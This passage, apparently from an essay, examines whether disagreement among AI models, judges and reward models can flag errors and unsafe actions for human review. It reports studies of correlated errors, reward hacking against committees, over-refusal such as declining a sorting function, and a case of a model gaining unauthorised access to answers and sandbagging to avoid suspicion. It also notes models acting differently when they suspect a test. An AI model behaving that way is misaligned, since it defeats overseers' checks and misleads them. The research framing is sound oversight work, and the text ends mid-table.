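Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the better checker wrongly accepts 50.

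| Correlation ρ | False claims both accept | Better checker's errors exposed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 38 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 12 | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these error rates) | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Even with a correlation of 0.3, checking for disagreement misses about half of the better checker's errors. Most flags also don't correspond to its errors, since the two checkers disagree on about 101 of the 1,000 false claims and the better one is wrong on only 25 of those. Disagreements about true claims would add more flags.

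Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. They compared each model's yes-or-no answers with the predictions of a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. The probes' errors could have been less correlated than the answers' errors, because two models might give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

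The probes had lower false agreement than the answers because they were more accurate. After the researchers adjusted the answers to accept as many claims as the probes, false agreement occurred on 13.3% of false claims for answers and 9.1% for probes. The part expected from independent errors was 9.3% for answers and 5.4% for probes, while the part due to correlation was nearly the same, at 4.0% and 3.7%. The probes also had the advantage of being trained on labelled claims. A second type of probe gave similar results.

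Pairing models from different families didn't help much either. It lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, partly because two families each had only one, less accurate model. Without those two families, false agreement was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring it for a particular pair is far more informative than knowing which companies built the models.

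On average, a second model exposed 39% of the better model's wrong acceptances with one type of probe and 43% with the other.

### Contradictory claims

Calculating false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two checkers share some errors even when this is unknown. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", and ask both checkers about each claim separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both checkers accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The fraction of pairs where this happens is called the consistency floor, because false agreement can't be lower.

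Suppose two checkers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true claim. The consistency floor is then 6%, and the actual rate of false agreement is 10%.

The floor can miss an error if either checker accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. If both do this, they agree and neither contradicts itself, so without the labels nobody can distinguish this from both checkers being right. There is also no useful upper limit, because everything both checkers accept could be false as far as their answers show.

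The floor is more informative for some checkers than for others. At the models' ordinary yes-or-no setting, contradictions accounted for 71 to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, largely because the models answered yes too often. After the researchers corrected this bias, the range fell to 30 to 78%. For the probes, it was 5 to 77%. A checker trained to be consistent may have a floor near zero and still share many errors with another checker. The method also fails if a badly written pair contains two true claims or two false ones, which could easily happen if a language model writes the opposites.

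On the three harder datasets with such pairs, after correcting for the models' habit of answering yes, 8 to 37% of the pairs in which both models accepted the same claim were false agreements. Contradictions alone showed that the rate was at least 2 to 11%. These rates are high partly because every pair contains a false claim. If most of the claims a system judged were true, a smaller share of what both models accepted would be false.

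Gorbett and colleagues also tried to find individual shared errors. They ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close the less certain probe came to rejecting them. Among the top tenth, 23% were shared errors, compared with 10% in a random selection. A classifier trained on known shared errors had an AUROC of 0.82 on claims from the same dataset but only about 0.64 on new datasets, much as the PROBE classifier for potentials did worse on unfamiliar chemistry. Giving the classifier the second model's activations as well as the first's did not improve it.

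### Correlated errors across many models

Larger studies of language models also find correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Across 349 models on harder questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

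Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. More worryingly, more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend among 130 models when comparing those of similar accuracy from different developers.

Disagreement can expose a smaller share of errors as models improve, if their errors also become more correlated. For two checkers with the same error rate p and error correlation ρ, coverage, the share of one checker's errors that the other contradicts, is (1 − p)(1 − ρ). With an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, coverage is 63% and both checkers accept 3.7% of false claims. If the error rate falls to 2% but the correlation rises to 0.6, coverage drops to 39%, although the system is safer overall because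 both checkers accept only 1.2% of false claims.

Correlated errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used in place of an answer key overrated models less accurate than itself, because it graded mistakes it shared with them as correct. This is a reason for some caution about the results from Hamidieh and colleagues, who used a language model to decide which answers were right.

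### Nine judges and two votes

Adding more models helps less than the size of the panel suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. To express how much independent information the panel contained, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

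n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. (The squared error of a committee of potentials shrinks in the same way when its members' errors are correlated.)

The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and its best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The correct label is debatable on items where people disagree, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items with at least 80% human agreement.

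Kohli warns against relying on unanimous verdicts, which were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. But a panel that adds little accuracy can still be useful for deciding what to check. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and split on the other 681. The majority was right on only 63.1% of the split items, which therefore accounted for about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. Sending every split item to a human would have caught 90% of the errors but required reviewing 68% of the items.

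### When every model is wrong

The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails. The table shows two invented sets of results for models A, B and C on four questions.

| Question | Models wrong, first set | Models wrong, second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B | A |
| 3 | A, C | B |
| 4 | B, C | C |

In both sets, each model is wrong twice and each pair of models is wrong together once, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But all three models are wrong together only in the second set.

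In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) looked for such joint failures among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but the results suggest that all the models fail together more often than the pairwise correlations imply.

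A vote can't produce the right answer if no model has it, but the models may still disagree. If they all give different wrong answers, the split warns the user. Liu separates these cases with a formula for the rate at which all M models give the same wrong answer:

shared-error rate = s^M × (probability that all M models are wrong)

Here s is the probability that a model that is wrong gives one particular, common wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on the same 10% of questions, they all give that wrong answer on 0.6% of all questions when s is 0.5, and on 6.6% when s is 0.9. This method should therefore work better on problems with many possible wrong answers than on multiple-choice questions or yes-or-no claims, unless a common misconception leads every model to the same mistake.

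### Where agreement has been reliable

Liu's own results are the most favourable to using disagreement as a warning. Four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) wrote programs for HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks. Liu ran the programs on the same inputs and counted them as agreeing if they produced identical outputs. When all the programs agreed, they passed hidden tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they didn't. Comparing outputs ignores differences in how the programs were written and doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. It can still miss a bug that every program shares, or one that the chosen inputs don't trigger.

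On MATH-500, the four models were unanimous on 85% of problems, and those answers were right 99.5% of the time. On 60 harder competition problems, every unanimous answer was right. Unanimous answers were less reliable on multiple-choice questions, with 76.9% right on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of the shared errors on GPQA occurred because every model applied the same convention, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

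The published accuracies are enough to work out what would happen if a human reviewed every question on which the panel split.

| Panel and task | Share reviewed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, MATH-500 | 15% | 91% | 27% |
| Liu, GPQA | 87% | 95% | 69% |
| Liu, MMLU-Pro | 52% | 74% | 77% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 68% | 90% | 37% |

Only the mathematics panel comes close to being a practical trigger for review. It split on 15% of the problems, and reviewing those would catch 91% of the errors, while reviewing the same number at random would catch about 15%. On GPQA, recall is high mainly because the panel split on nearly every question.

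The GPQA and MMLU-Pro figures may also be a poor guide to current models. Liu's panel got only 46% of MMLU-Pro questions right by majority vote, whereas Chen measured 85% for one of the panel's members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a sample from the same benchmark. Something in Liu's set-up probably lowered the scores, perhaps too little room for reasoning or a fault in how the models' answers were read. If so, it could also have affected the rate of shared errors.

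Liu also tested disagreement as a trigger for extra computation. Two models answered every problem, and the other two answered only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500 this matched the full panel's accuracy of 95.6%, with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four. The first two models disagreed on most of the hard problems, so Liu didn't need to know in advance which ones were hard.

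### Agreement without an answer key

Disagreement is harder to test where the correct answer is a matter of judgement. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) asked three models from different companies to diagnose why school pupils had gone wrong in 100 extracts from mathematics tutoring sessions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the diagnoses that two human raters settled on after discussion. The models often inferred a gap in the pupil's understanding where the humans did not.

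The two human raters had an agreement score of only 0.59 before their discussion, so the models matched the final diagnoses about as well as one person matched another. The sample also contained extra cases of the types that are hardest to tell apart. All three models received the same instructions and 17 worked examples, which may have made their answers more alike. Even so, someone who saw only the models' agreement with each other would have greatly overestimated how well they matched the human diagnoses.

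Disagreement between models on a question of fact is a good reason to check the answer, but a unanimous answer is only as reliable as earlier unanimous answers to similar questions. In these tests, the error rate of unanimous answers ranged from zero on the competition problems to about 30% on MMLU-Pro. As with interatomic potentials, the only way to find the error rate for a new kind of question is to check some of the unanimous answers against a trusted source.

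## Which unsafe behaviour would make models disagree

Someone overseeing an AI agent has to decide whether its actions are acceptable, without reference answers to check against. Each part of the materials scientists' loop still has a counterpart in AI oversight, but several of them work differently.

| Atomistic simulation | Oversight of AI | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A situation and an action in it | The record may leave out relevant facts |
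| Predicted force | A judgement of how safe the action is | People have to invent the scale |
| Reference calculation | A human verdict | Two people may give different verdicts |
| Committee of potentials | Copies of the acting model, separate judges or reward models | Members often share much of their training |
| Simulation driven by the potential | An AI system at work | Training may have taught it to satisfy the committee, and it may notice a check |
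| Adding the label to the training data | Retraining on flagged behaviour | It may learn to avoid the flag |

A researcher can compare a force disagreement of 0.05 eV/Å with the largest error they would accept. Safety scores have no unit, and a one-point gap between scores out of 5 may mean different things to different judges. The disagreement threshold for safety scores therefore has to be set using cases that people have already judged.

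Those human verdicts are less consistent than DFT, which gives the same answer every time at the same settings. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two language models rated the safety of 80 examples. The people's ratings of final responses correlated at 0.78 with each other and 0.82 with the models' ratings, so a model's rating predicted a person's rating about as well as another person's did.

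Elsewhere, people and models differ systematically. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) scored how safely voice agents handled irreversible actions, such as locking a SIM card. On telecom tasks, all three human annotators gave much higher scores than the language-model judges, around 0.8 to 1.0 compared with about 0.15 to 0.25. When an agent passed a risky request to a person, the judges sometimes credited its caution and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the task. On retail tasks, in at least one case, whether the human score was higher or lower than the judge's depended on which annotator was used for comparison.

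DFT also approximates a single true energy, whereas reasonable people can disagree about whether a joke is hateful, and may still disagree after a slower, more careful review.

### What the members could disagree about

The simplest committee consists of copies of the acting model, each deciding what it would do. If seven of ten copies would delete a folder of old backups and three would ask first, the decision was close for that model.

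Separate judges read and assess what the agent did, and they can disagree about the facts, the meaning of a rule or the seriousness of a breach. Reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, give each response a numerical score. Their scores can differ because the models reward different features of a response.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used copies of one model on a large scale, though as judges rather than actors. Three differently prompted copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, classified 2.46 million outputs. They were unanimous on 75.1%, and nearly all the rest went to a further adjudication stage. In the end, 5,502 outputs, or 0.2%, were flagged for human audit, a workload people could manage. But the agreement figures measure only how consistent the copies were with each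 other, not how many of the 1.84 million unanimous labels a person would have rejected.

Whether the models disagree depends on why the behaviour is unsafe. The table applies the lessons from interatomic potentials to a hypothetical agent told to free up disk space.

| Kind of unsafe behaviour | Example | Would copies disagree? | Would separate models disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation | The agent meets a storage system absent from its training | often, unless all overlook what is new | often, with the same exception |
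| Unclear rule | Nobody said whether backups count as "old files" | sometimes | often |
| Fault of one model | One model habitually deletes without asking | rarely | usually |
| Fault from common training | Every model treats silence as consent | rarely | rarely |
| Hidden purpose | The agent deletes a log to conceal its own mistake | rarely | only if something visible gives it away |

These are expectations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

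### Unfamiliar situations

Reward models tend to disagree on unfamiliar material. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data like the training data. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 new responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as a language model trained to score well on one of them produced less ordinary text.

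Disagreement of this kind does not necessarily track error. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that a reward-model committee's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and that selecting training data by disagreement did no better than selecting it at random. They suspected this was because all the committee's members came from one pretrained network.

An agent can also overlook what makes a situation new. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, so the agent learned to run right. It would then run past the coin in the test, where the coin could be anywhere.

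The researchers let the agent ask an expert for help when its action probabilities looked uncertain. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and asking at random moments worked better. To find out why, they trained two helper programs directly on the test levels. The one that saw the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal features asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%), which suggests that the agent didn't represent the coin at all.

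The experiment used a single agent, so it doesn't test committees. But copies trained the same way would probably all have ignored the coin, much as potentials with the same cutoff all ignore a charge beyond it.

### Unclear rules

The best evidence that disagreement can find a safety-related problem comes from a study of model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in these documents in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They had language models write requests that set two values from a list of 3,307 against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

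Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Disagreement on a request was the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores on one value or the other, whichever was larger. On more than 70,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially.

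They then checked whether disagreement was a sign of a fault in the rules. Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI and were supposed to follow the same published specification. Three judge models read that specification and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. In the table, "flagged" means the verdict was "non-compliant" or "ambiguous".

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one of five answers flagged | All five flagged |
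|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column is partly explained by the fact that five different answers are more likely than five similar ones to include a bad one. The last column is more informative, because varied answers should make it more likely that at least one complies. If all five differ and all five break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. For some requests, helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions.

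The judges often disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of answers and o3 flagged 35.5%, and the three judges' kappa was only 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. o3 rated the resulting course compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it inaccurate because it left out established science. Disagreements like this show where the specification needs clearer wording.

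Some disagreement was harmless. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, and the judges passed every answer. The requests were designed to be difficult, so the percentages don't apply to everyday use.

Models judging safety disagree most where the rules are least settled. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports how six models judged answers to two groups of requests. The first involved violence and other overt harms, and the second involved advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions such as hiring. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. When the models judged whether English answers were safe, alpha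 was 0.60 for the first group and −0.04 for the second. They still gave the same label 74% of the time in the second group, because most of them called nearly everything safe.

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of those answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. A committee that included it would disagree on most requests for financial advice. From the first few flags, a reviewer would learn that they need to settle whether models should give this advice, but later flags would do little to help them identify dangerous answers.

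### Contested cases and costly decisions

Two content moderation studies from October 2026 tested signals for deciding which comments to send to a human. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) used 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who called it toxic. A fast commercial model estimated the probability p that each comment was toxic and answered six narrower questions, such as whether it was a threat or an insult.

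Yadav compared two signals. The first is the model's own uncertainty, 1 − |2p − 1|, which is highest when p is one half. The second, the spread over questions, uses six narrower questions put to the same model as a kind of committee. It is the average entropy of the six answers, which is high when several of them are close to one half.

The model's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for finding the quarter of comments that divided raters most. The spread over questions had an AUROC of 0.75. The model was often confident about sarcastic comments that people disagreed on.

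The order reversed when the aim was to avoid costly decisions. Yadav set the cost of leaving up a toxic comment at 5, the cost of removing an acceptable one at 1, and the cost of a human review at 0.5. If the share of raters who object is taken as the probability that a comment is toxic, the expected costs are:

| Raters who call it toxic | Leave it up | Remove it | Human review | Saved by review |
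|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 1 in 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Review reduces loss the most for comments that one rater in six finds toxic. It doesn't help with the most divisive comments, because removing them incurs no more loss than reviewing them. On a combined measure of loss, where lower is better, selection by the model's own uncertainty scored 0.504, selection by the spread over questions 0.542, and random selection 0.546.

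Even the better signal worked by luck. The model overstated toxicity, so a stated probability of 0.5 corresponded to about 24% of raters calling a comment toxic, which happens to be near one in six. Yadav recommends correcting the probabilities first, then finding the automatic decision with the lower expected loss for each comment and reviewing the comments where that loss is highest. This method depends on the losses chosen for each kind of error, and on treating a split in opinion as a chance of being wrong, which Yadav acknowledges is a modelling choice.

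The spread over questions was worse than native confidence at finding divisive comments for three specialised toxicity classifiers. Its AUROC fell to 0.52 on a second dataset, which covered hate speech.

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) compared models' reasons as well as their verdicts on 1,000 comments from the same hate-speech collection. Five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano decided whether to keep or remove each comment. Each copy had instructions to emphasise a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. The researchers converted the written justifications into lists of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. They counted the verdicts as agreeing if at least four of the five matched.

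| Reasons | Verdicts | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about comments on which the copies gave similar reasons but reached opposite verdicts. For example, one comment accused an unnamed group of destroying everything. The copies cited the same degrading language and political context but weighed them differently.

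This pattern identified the most contested quarter of comments with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the difference in reasons alone and 0.66 for the split in votes alone. The advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same instructions.

The improvement is modest but useful, because the copies split on 762 of the 1,000 comments, more than anyone would want to review. Reviewing only the 127 with similar reasons would catch at most about half of the 250 most contested. Oddly, comments were more likely to be contested when the copies agreed for similar reasons than when they agreed for different ones, although Wawer and Chudziak treat the first group as suitable for automatic decisions. That group has only 41 comments, but agreement for different reasons may well be better evidence that a verdict is uncontroversial. The study measured divided opinion rather than wrong decisions,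 so it doesn't show how many moderation errors the method would catch.

### Faults of one model

A committee should be good at catching a fault that only one model has, if the other members come from different developers. Zhang and colleagues called an answer an outlier if its score differed by at least 4 points from the scores of at least nine of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most outliers. Grok 4 told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, and some Claude models wouldn't simply write a short sorting function because the user had mentioned an assignment.

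Comparing models from several companies exposed Grok 4's voting advice, which ten copies of Grok 4 might all have given. The researchers examined examples, though, and didn't count how many outliers were real faults. An outlier can also be the only model that is right, as when eleven models share a bad habit and the twelfth doesn't, so a reviewer shouldn't automatically side with the majority.

### Faults that every member shares

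All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because no topic is off limits under the specification. Some people will think the rule is wrong and the models were right to refuse. Either way, the models agreed, so a trigger based on disagreement would not have flagged the conflict.

Shared faults of judgement are harder to count than the shared factual errors that Kohli and others measured, since people may dispute whether a fault exists. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that judges' scores alone can't reveal these shared faults. As with potentials, comparing the members' outputs cancels any error they share. If three judges give a response 7, 7 and 8, it may be worth 7, or all three may have overrated a response worth 2, and only a check from outside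 the committee can distinguish the two cases.

Errors in the outside check can look like errors by the judges. If the judges are perfect and a human reviewer is one point too harsh on a response, every judge appears one point too lenient. Afrin and Shihab propose using two independent checks, calculating the judges' apparent error against each, multiplying the two figures and averaging the products over many cases. Independent noise in the checks cancels, leaving the judges' real errors, but errors from a blind spot that both reviewers share don't cancel.

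### Training against a committee

Developers train language models to score well with reward models, which pushes a language model towards responses that the reward models overrate, and it can settle on them. Similarly, a simulation moves atoms towards lower predicted energy, so it can settle on an arrangement whose energy the potential underestimates. Averaging several reward models reduces errors that only one of them makes, but the language model can still exploit errors that they all make.

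Afrin and Shihab calculated how bad this can get in a simple search, which generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. Let v be the variance of the judges' average error. As with potentials, it shrinks as members are added, but not to zero if their errors are correlated. As long as large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the chosen response is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K). If each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the limits are:

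| Responses searched | One judge | Five, independent | Five, correlation 0.5 | Unlimited, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 2.63 | 1.18 | 2.04 | 1.86 |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 1.66 | 2.88 | 2.63 |

If the judges' errors follow a bell curve exactly and are equally correlated between every pair of judges, the spread of a response's scores is independent of their average. Searching harder for a high-scoring response then makes the judges overrate the winner more, without making them disagree about it more.

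In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues argued that committees of reward models effectively prevent this problem, based on tests with synthetic preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and were less optimistic, though their committees did help. In one test, their largest reward models picked the best of many summaries. A single model's pick beat the untuned system's summary 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a committee whose members shared a pretrained network and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

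But even the more varied committee rewarded undesirable behaviour. After training, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Every committee member gave higher scores to outputs with these changes. Subtracting the members' disagreement from the score made little difference because, like the energy penalty in the water simulation, this keeps the system where the members agree, even if they are all wrong there.

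Two newer papers reach similar conclusions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators first became more accurate on grade-school mathematics, then less accurate while its reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with a committee of n unbiased reward models, the gap between the trained model and the best possible one shrinks like 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, the trained model instead approaches the one that is best under the biased reward as the committee grows.

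In Afrin and Shihab's own test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems, but choosing by the average of five judges gave a correct answer for only 10%. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 7.5%, and the gap between the average and that judge is small enough to be due to chance.

A committee that helped to train a system is a poor choice for deciding when to review it, because training has already discouraged much of the behaviour the committee's members would have disagreed about.

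### Behaviour that hides its purpose

Training can also produce a fault that ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act identically, so the members of a committee won't disagree.

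The researchers exposed the difference by giving two copies of one model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The tested models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

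The copies disagreed because they differed in the belief that causes the fault, just as a potential with a longer cutoff would expose an error shared by the rest of the ensemble. However, the researchers had to suspect the fault first and retrain the model for each comparison, so the method is better suited to investigating a model than to checking live actions.

There is no direct evidence here about whether judges would disagree, because Højmark and colleagues did not show the actions to a committee of judges and none of the other studies tested judges on concealed motives. Disagreement probably depends on what the judges can see. A judge who knows about the promise can object when the model breaks it. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately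 worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Judges who saw only that solution would have had no reason to object.

An interatomic potential makes the same error on a configuration whether or not anyone checks it with DFT, so a random sample of checked predictions represents the rest. A language model may act differently if it suspects a test. This is partly why Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. In transcripts they selected as examples, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Another, GPT-5.5, treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

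If a model behaves better when it expects a check, the reviewed cases will look safer than the unreviewed ones. Any threshold or conformal interval based on the reviewed cases will be too optimistic. Copies of the model wouldn't correct this, because they would receive the same signs of a test and probably respond the same way.

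## Thresholds, human reviewers, audits and retraining

Suppose the agent told to free up disk space is about to delete a folder of old backups, but three of its ten copies would ask first. This disagreement triggers a flag, and somebody has to decide whether it warrants human review.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, H the cost of the harm and c the cost of a review. Letting the action go ahead costs pH on average. If a review always prevents the harm, it costs c whatever the reviewer finds. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

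pH > c, or equivalently p > c/H

If losing the backups would cost 500 times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever the probability that the deletion is a mistake is above 0.2%. If anyone can restore the folder in a few seconds, the cost of a mistake, H, may be smaller than the cost of a review, c, in which case a review isn't worth it even when the deletion is certainly a mistake.

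The rule requires the probability of harm, p, which a seven-to-three split doesn't give directly. Developers can estimate p by having people judge past cases with the same split, much as a materials scientist converts a force disagreement into an expected error. If 8 out of 1,000 such actions were harmful, p is about 0.8%, four times the threshold.

If reviewers stop only a share r of the harmful actions they see, a review is worthwhile only when prH > c. With r at 50%, the threshold in the example doubles to 0.4%. Worse reviewers should therefore get fewer cases, unless their reviews improve.

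The penalties assigned to different errors can determine which escalation policy is best. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a guard, a program that scores how risky a coding agent's next action is and either allows it or sends it to a human. The penalty was 50 for allowing an action that nobody should approve, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for a needless review. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost everything to a human, because the guard could catch the dangerous actions only by also flagging nearly every safe one. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio of penalties would have changed this result.

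### Thresholds that models set for themselves

An agent can also decide for itself when to ask. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how eight language models make this decision. In its version of the cost rule, the agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − c/H, where c is the cost of a review and H is the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%.

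Each model first predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether raters called a comment toxic. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared cases with different stated accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. They call this accuracy the model's implicit threshold.

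| Family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | mini 53%, nano 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B 56%, 397B 81% |
| Mistral | Small 24B 85%, Mixtral 8x7B over 100% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick 92%, 3.3 70B over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, by the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. By the cost rule, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error were about twice as bad as a review, and Llama 4 Maverick as if it were about twelve times as bad. Nobody had given either model these ratios. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

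The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and estimated how accurate each model thought it was by working out which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on comments.

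They then tried to move two of the models towards the 75% threshold. The table shows how often each made the cheaper choice.

| Change to the set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states that an error costs four times as much as a review | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation did better still. The model made the right choice almost every time if the prompt stated the accuracy, even on film recommendations, which the examples did not cover. Without that figure, it did the same calculation with an invented accuracy, typically 75 to 85%, and was right only 48 to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as a review.

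The study's models are no longer the newest, and its tasks were all yes-or-no predictions. Still, the hard part was estimating the probability, since the arithmetic was easy to teach. A committee's disagreement could provide that estimate if people had calibrated it on similar cases, though the study didn't test this.

### A million actions with a hundred unsafe ones

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them unsafe, and the committee flags 80% of the unsafe actions and 1% of the others.

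| | Unsafe | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
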